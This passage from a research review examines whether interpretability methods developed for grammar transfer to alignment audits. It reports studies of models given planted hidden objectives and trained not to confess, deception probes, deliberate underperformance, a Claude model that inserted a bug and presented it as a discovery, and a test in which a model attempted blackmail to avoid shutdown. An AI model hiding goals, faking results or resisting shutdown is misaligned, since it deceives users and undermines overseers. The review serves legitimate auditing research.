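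McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the clock and pizza are versions of one algorithm, related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. The networks do something similar but approximate. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the groups together single out one. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently.

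Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, claiming that the networks are alike even in detail. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, one of each kind. In both, the inputs to a group of first-layer neurons formed the same flat disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle produces. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed nearly the same pattern, whether or not their attention weights were trainable. On this account, the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

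That seems a strong reply to the claim that the networks *represent* the numbers differently, but the networks still aren't identical. On Zhong and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean that confidence depends on the distance between a and b, the equal-weight network scored 0.17 and the other 0.85. Both sides may be right at their own level of description, so anyone who claims that two models share a mechanism has to specify the level.

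### The case for convergence

The modular addition dispute is part of a wider one about universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar data arrive at similar internal solutions. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argued that representations converge even between networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. If they are right, plain and syntactic models trained on the same sentences should have similar representations.

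*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found supporting evidence in real language models. The researchers compared a Mamba model with 130 million parameters to Pythia, a transformer with 160 million, both trained on the same text. They used sparse autoencoders to split each model's vectors into features. For each Pythia feature, they then searched for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens.

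| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with its autoencoders retrained | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture thus seems to matter little more than changing the random seed. The comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has twice as many layers, and so twice as many candidate features for the best match. For grammar, it matters more that the closest matches were mostly simple features, which respond to a single word, suffix or punctuation mark. Complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, so two models could share nearly all their word-level features and still handle clauses differently.

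*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) reports that 99.98 percent of Mamba's features align closely with those of a smaller Pythia model. Nagaraj tentatively links the remaining 0.02 percent to rigid syntax. This link rests on a qualitative reading of very few features, so it justifies examining syntax but doesn't yet establish anything about it.

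Finding matching features in two models also doesn't show that the models use them in the same way. Wang, Ge and colleagues examined one mechanism, the circuits for induction, and found them similar in overall structure. But Mamba's short convolution often caused it to store information about a token at the next position. Arora and colleagues found the same kind of shift in their much smaller networks, which makes it more likely that the shift is a real difference between the architectures.

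In experiments with lists of symbols, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues found that they could closely approximate the internal vectors of simple feed-forward networks, recurrent networks and transformers by combining representations of items and their positions. This suggests that different networks converge on a similar abstract code for structure, although they can still differ in how they compute and use it.

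### Comparing syntactic models with their controls

At a billion parameters, the best tree model and its pause control tie on general tasks, but the tree model leads by 2.4 points on the SG suites. Neither result shows whether the two models use the same mechanism. Both could track phrases in the same way, with the tree model doing so slightly more accurately.

To settle the matter, researchers could train several runs of each model and compare them on one grammatical task, such as choosing the verb in *The skater the officers love is happy*. They would change *skater* to *skaters*, restore the original vector at one position, and measure how much of the preference for *is* over *are* returns:

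share recovered = (m_restored − m_changed) / (m_original − m_changed),

where m is the log of the odds of *is* against *are*.

Suppose that restoring the symbol that closes the subject recovers 80 percent of the preference in the tree model, while in the control, restoring the pause at the same point recovers only 10 percent and restoring *skater* recovers 70. The two models would then carry the subject's number through different positions. As with the clock and pizza, however, they could still be using one algorithm with its data stored in different places. A further test would be to edit the clause boundary inside each model, as Ravfogel and colleagues did in BERT. If both models then made the verb agree with *officers*, they would share at least the step of using the boundary to choose the noun. If only the tree model switched, that would be evidence of a deeper difference, provided the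 edit had changed the boundary information in both.

Two comparisons would help to rule out other explanations:

- **Runs of the same design.** A difference between the tree model and its control should count only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same model. Wang, Ge and colleagues used this kind of baseline for features.
- **Equal scores and equal text.** To match the tree model on agreement, the control would probably need more training text, which might itself change the mechanism. Researchers should therefore compare the models once with equal scores and once with equal text.

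No published study seems to have compared the internal workings of a syntactic language model and a plain one with equal scores. Arora and colleagues came closest in method, but they used synthetic tasks and did not include a model trained on parse trees. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues edited grammatical structure in only one large language model.

Models warmed up on bracket languages may be the easiest to study first, because every position and layer has an obvious match in their plain counterparts. They are also better at retrieval, which gives researchers a specific behaviour to trace. Researchers could test whether the warm-up strengthens the copying mechanism that a plain transformer would learn anyway or produces a different one.

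## Whether readable grammar helps in auditing for goals and deception

In an alignment audit, investigators check whether a model has hidden goals, deceptive tendencies or other unwanted dispositions. Readable grammar could help them if a syntactic language model's parse trees reveal something about its goals, or if the methods that researchers developed for studying grammar also work for studying goals.

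### From clause boundaries to goals

The argument for transfer is that methods for finding clause boundaries in a transformer might also find goals. Grammar is abstract, since a noun's role as subject depends on the structure of the sentence and not on the noun's spelling or position. Plain transformers learn such distinctions from unlabeled text. Researchers have located some of them in the networks' internal vectors, and have edited those vectors to change the model's choice of verb in the way grammar predicts. A goal would also be abstract and learned without labels, and if it matters at all, it would affect the model's behavior.

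Each premise about grammar has good support, but the conclusion rests on an analogy between grammar and goals. It holds only if goals resemble grammar in the ways that made the methods work, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

Linguists largely agree on which words belong to a relative clause, so Ravfogel and colleagues could train classifiers on labelled examples. Pairs such as *The teacher* and *The teachers* also let researchers vary one property while holding the rest constant. Researchers have no comparable set of labelled examples for goals. They also can't write a pair of prompts that differ only in the model's goal, because the goal is a property of the model. The nearest substitute is a pair of models, one of which has been trained to have a chosen goal. Researchers can then check their results against a known answer, but only for goals they thought to train in.

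Grammar and goals also differ in scope. Subject-verb agreement depends on words within one sentence, whereas a goal shows in a pattern of behaviour across situations. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained one model to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and to treat everyone else normally. Any one of its positive replies looks normal, so an auditor has to compare its replies to different people.

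Training doesn't reward a model for hiding which noun is the subject. But developers would try to remove a goal they objected to if they saw signs of it, so training could favour models in which those signs don't appear. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and research on subject-verb agreement doesn't have a comparable problem.

Researchers who looked for grammatical number and clause boundaries also knew from linguistics that these should determine the verb's form. An auditor usually starts without knowing whether a model has a hidden goal or what it is.

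### One tree for an honest and a deceptive report

The trees themselves have a more basic limitation, because a parse describes the form of a sentence and not its relation to the facts. Suppose a coding model runs a test, the test fails, and the model reports the result to its user. It could write either of these:

(S (NP The test NP) (VP failed VP) S)

(S (NP The test NP) (VP passed VP) S)

The first report is honest. The second is false, and it is deceptive if the model has the result in its context and writes the sentence to mislead the user. The two reports have identical brackets, and a Transformer Grammar would apply the same structural mask to both, so neither the brackets nor the order in which it combines the words would distinguish them.

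Bayes' rule shows how little an auditor learns from the tree T:

odds(deceptive given T) = odds(deceptive) · p(T | deceptive) / p(T | honest).

If honest and deceptive reports use this tree equally often, the last fraction is 1. An auditor who expected one report in twenty to be deceptive would still expect one in twenty after reading the parse. If the test had passed, the same sentence, *The test passed*, would be honest. So to tell whether a report is deceptive, the auditor needs to know what information the model had, as well as the complete sentence.

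Grammar could still provide a weak statistical clue. A model hiding its part in an error might write *The file was deleted* more often than *I deleted the file*. If the passive were twice as common in deceptive reports as in honest ones, seeing it would raise an auditor's estimate that a report is deceptive from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent. But honest writers often use the passive too, and an auditor can detect it by running an ordinary parser on any model's output.

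A syntactic model might help indirectly, by narrowing where auditors have to look. A Transformer Grammar passes on only one vector from each finished sentence, so auditors would have one vector to search per sentence instead of one per word. They would still need a way to interpret that vector, which the parse doesn't provide.

### A planted objective and 56 models with hidden behaviours

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known audit experiment, which used no parse trees. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. They taught the model that reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, have certain fixed biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate or for answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to satisfy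 these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The teams did not know the objective, and the experiment tested both black-box access (only the model's inputs and outputs) and white-box access (its internals as well). According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the objective. This shows that people can uncover a planted objective, but four teams are too few to rank the methods they used, and the same people cannot repeat the game once they know the answer. In a later game they also describe, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

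To make such experiments repeatable, researchers replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, one per copy. The behaviours include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which makes 56 models in total.

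The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tools. The agent could always chat with the model, and most of the time it had one additional tool:

| Additional tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
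|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's vectors towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. The helper model improved their scores by writing many varied prompts and collecting the answers. Without it, the same three techniques scored between 34.5 and 35.0 percent, no better than chat alone. All the scores are somewhat inflated, because an agent that gets ten guesses can sometimes succeed by listing common faults.

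White-box tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for those trained on documents and by 3.8 for those trained on conversations. No tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points for the conversation-trained models with the stronger training.

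Two of the white-box tools resemble methods that worked on grammar. One is sparse autoencoders, which Marks, Rager and colleagues used to find circuits for agreement. In auditing, the autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, but they did help with one model that was biased against AI regulation. The agent found that bias in 8 of 16 attempts with autoencoder features and in 1 of 16 without them. The useful features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so they identified a topic rather than a grammatical relation.

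Honesty steering resembles the edits to clause boundaries in BERT. In both, researchers collect pairs of inputs that differ in one property, find the direction in vector space that separates them, and shift the model's vectors along it. For honesty steering, the pairs were honest and dishonest responses. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads. When an edit makes BERT choose *are* instead of *is*, anyone can check whether grammar predicts the change, but an auditor has no comparable rule for checking a confession.

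These results are evidence against easy transfer from grammar to auditing, but they don't test it directly because nobody used the same tools on the same model for both.

The audits also show why the lack of a hypothesis matters. For the model that fakes programming solutions, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems. These features are closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that revealed relevant evidence when tested alone often failed to improve the complete audit.

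Goals that develop during ordinary training may be harder to find than these. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such goals could be more diffuse, whereas narrow training of this kind changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's representations.

### Deception probes and false alarms

Some auditors look for deception itself instead of a particular goal, usually with a linear probe, the same kind of classifier that researchers use to detect clause boundaries. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on recorded tasks in which a Gemini agent used tools over several turns. The experimenters fed these recordings to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on internal vectors from its 27th layer.

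The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. This means that if one picks a deceptive case and a neutral case at random, the probe gives the deceptive one the higher score about 98 percent of the time. But an auditor has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm, and at realistic thresholds the probe missed many cases:

| Target | False alarms on neutral turns | Deceptive recordings detected |
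|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 2% | 56.8% |
| Falsification | 1% | 18.9% |
| Falsification, concealment or equivocation | 2% | 35.9% |

The false-alarm rate is per turn, so longer tasks are more likely to trigger at least one false alarm. If a task has 20 turns and false alarms occur independently at 2 percent per turn, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. If 10 of 1,000 such tasks involve falsification, the probe would flag about 6 of those 10, along with about 330 honest tasks. False alarms probably cluster in certain tasks, so fewer honest tasks would be flagged. Even so, the probe would be more useful for choosing which tasks to examine than for deciding which were deceptive.

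The design also limits what the probe can show about intentions, because Gemini produced the behaviour but the vectors come from GLM. The probe detects something in GLM's representation of the recording, much as a person might notice a suspicious passage in a transcript. It cannot show whether Gemini represented its own report as false. Probes on the deceiving model's own vectors could come closer to showing this, but, as with grammar, a model may encode information without using it.

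### Readable words with little grammar in them

Internal content that researchers can read as words is a more promising source of evidence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and applies it to several Claude models. The lens estimates which words an internal vector tends to make the model say, immediately or later in the text.

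To do this, they measure how a small change to the vector h at layer ℓ and position t would alter the final layer's vectors at that position and later ones. They average over positions and a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ estimates its typical contribution to the final layer. The model's output step then turns the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the readout. The method needs no annotated examples, which avoids one of the main obstacles to applying grammar probes to goals, but it does require the concept to correspond to a single token.

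The model uses at least some of this content. When the researchers replaced the direction for *France* with the one for *China*, the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this produced the expected answer 76 times, and doubling the strength of the swap increased that to 101.

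Grammar seems to depend very little on this part of the model. When given a Spanish passage and asked to name an author who wrote in that language, the model normally named a Spanish-language author. After a swap from *Spanish* to *French*, it named Victor Hugo but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Removing the strongest J-lens directions reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to near zero but hardly affected judgements of whether sentences were grammatical. Autoencoder features outside this part of the representation were mostly syntactic or tracked low-level details.

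Much of the content that interests auditors appears to be separate from grammar, which weakens the case that readable grammar would help them. In a recorded audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert one itself and present it as a discovery. The lens showed *fake* at the word *add*, before the model had written any word related to deception. A parse of that sentence would have identified *add* as a verb but would not have revealed the planned deception.

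The lens also detected the objective that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had planted. At the start of the model's replies, *reward* and *bias* appeared among the top 25 words even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a baseline model without the objective. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew the objective when they chose which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice these two among ordinary entries such as *chat* and *assistant*.

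A readout can also be ambiguous. With the fabricated bug, *fake* seemed to refer to the model's own deception. In another audit, it appeared when the model read false search results that someone else had supplied. In a third, it seemed to mean that the whole situation was a test.

In that third case, a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Normally, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71 percent of them it remarked that it was being tested. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as *fake*, *fictional* and *scenario*, it made such remarks in 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on signs that the situation was artificial, although it still declined in over 90 percent of runs.

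The ambiguity of *fake* suggests one way grammar research might help after all. A list containing *assistant*, *user* and *trick* does not show who is tricking whom. The method that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues used on sentences recovers roles of this kind. If it also worked on a model's representation of a situation, it could distinguish a model that detects deception from one that is planning it. Nobody has shown that it would, and it would have to recover the roles of the people and actions in the situation, not only those of the phrases in the text.

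*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents another method for getting fuller descriptions. One network turns an internal vector into text, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from that text. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction accurate. Unlike a list of words, the resulting sentences can state who does what. However, the training does not directly reward faithful explanations, so the researchers checked important findings with independent methods. On one auditing benchmark, agents with this tool did better than the baselines.

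Gurnee and colleagues caution that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass the part of the model that their lens can read. It would then be more like grammar than like deliberate reasoning, and methods that trace automatic computations, such as feature circuits for agreement, might be more useful than a readout of words. This may be the best reason to keep developing these methods on grammar, where researchers can check the answers.

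### What developers report in system cards

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In the card for the slightly older Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says its assessment is more uncertain after it learned of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents concerned models' behavior rather than anything researchers found inside them.

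Behaviour is also central to pre-release tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated behavioural audit across thousands of simulated scenarios as the company's most comprehensive alignment test. Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far. Outside organizations, including the evaluation group METR, also tested the model before release.

Anthropic also applies interpretability methods to transcripts from these audits. An investigator with white-box tools looks for internal states such as awareness of being tested, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect the state to a specific choice by the model. According to the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for the later Mythos 5.2 gives the share of transcripts scoring 6 or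 more for test awareness as 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2.

These figures make good behavioural scores harder to interpret. If awareness of a test influenced a choice in more than a third of Opus 5.5's transcripts, the model might have chosen differently in real use. As cheema objects, the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little indication of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed behaviour. A judge's score is also weaker evidence than an intervention like the one in the blackmail scenario. Still, a parse tree would not reveal the internal state that matters here, which is whether the model treats the situation as a test.

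### An experiment to test the transfer

None of these studies tests whether readable grammar helps auditors find goals or deception. The idea that what has worked on grammar will also work on goals and deception is therefore an inference, and the auditing results so far give little support for it.

To test whether the parse trees themselves help auditors, researchers could pretrain a syntactic language model, its pause-token control and a plain transformer on the same text. They would plant the same hidden behaviours in copies of all three and leave other copies unchanged. Auditors would then investigate the copies without knowing which were which, with equal time and the same tools. In half of the audits of the syntactic model, they would also see its parse trees.

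If the trees are informative, auditors should find more hidden behaviours when they can see the trees, and shuffling the displayed brackets should remove the advantage. If the syntactic model is easier to audit even with the trees hidden, the reason might be that its internal vectors are easier to interpret. Audits of the unchanged copies would show how often auditors report a behaviour that isn't there.

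The main difficulty is that the largest syntactic models in direct comparisons have only a billion parameters, while Sheshadri and colleagues planted their behaviours mainly in a model 70 times as large. A small model may not be able to learn a subtle hidden behaviour, so finding no benefit at that size would not rule out a benefit in frontier models.

Researchers could test whether the methods transfer using a single plain transformer, without a syntactic model. They could take a dozen ways of reading or editing internal vectors, measure how well each one works on grammar in that transformer, and then use each to audit copies of it with planted behaviours. If the methods transfer, the ones that do best on grammar should also find the most hidden behaviours. The researchers should run the same comparison with a property that is easy to check but not grammatical, such as the topic of a passage.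 If success on topics predicted success in audits equally well, grammar would be convenient for practising these methods but would have no special connection to goals.
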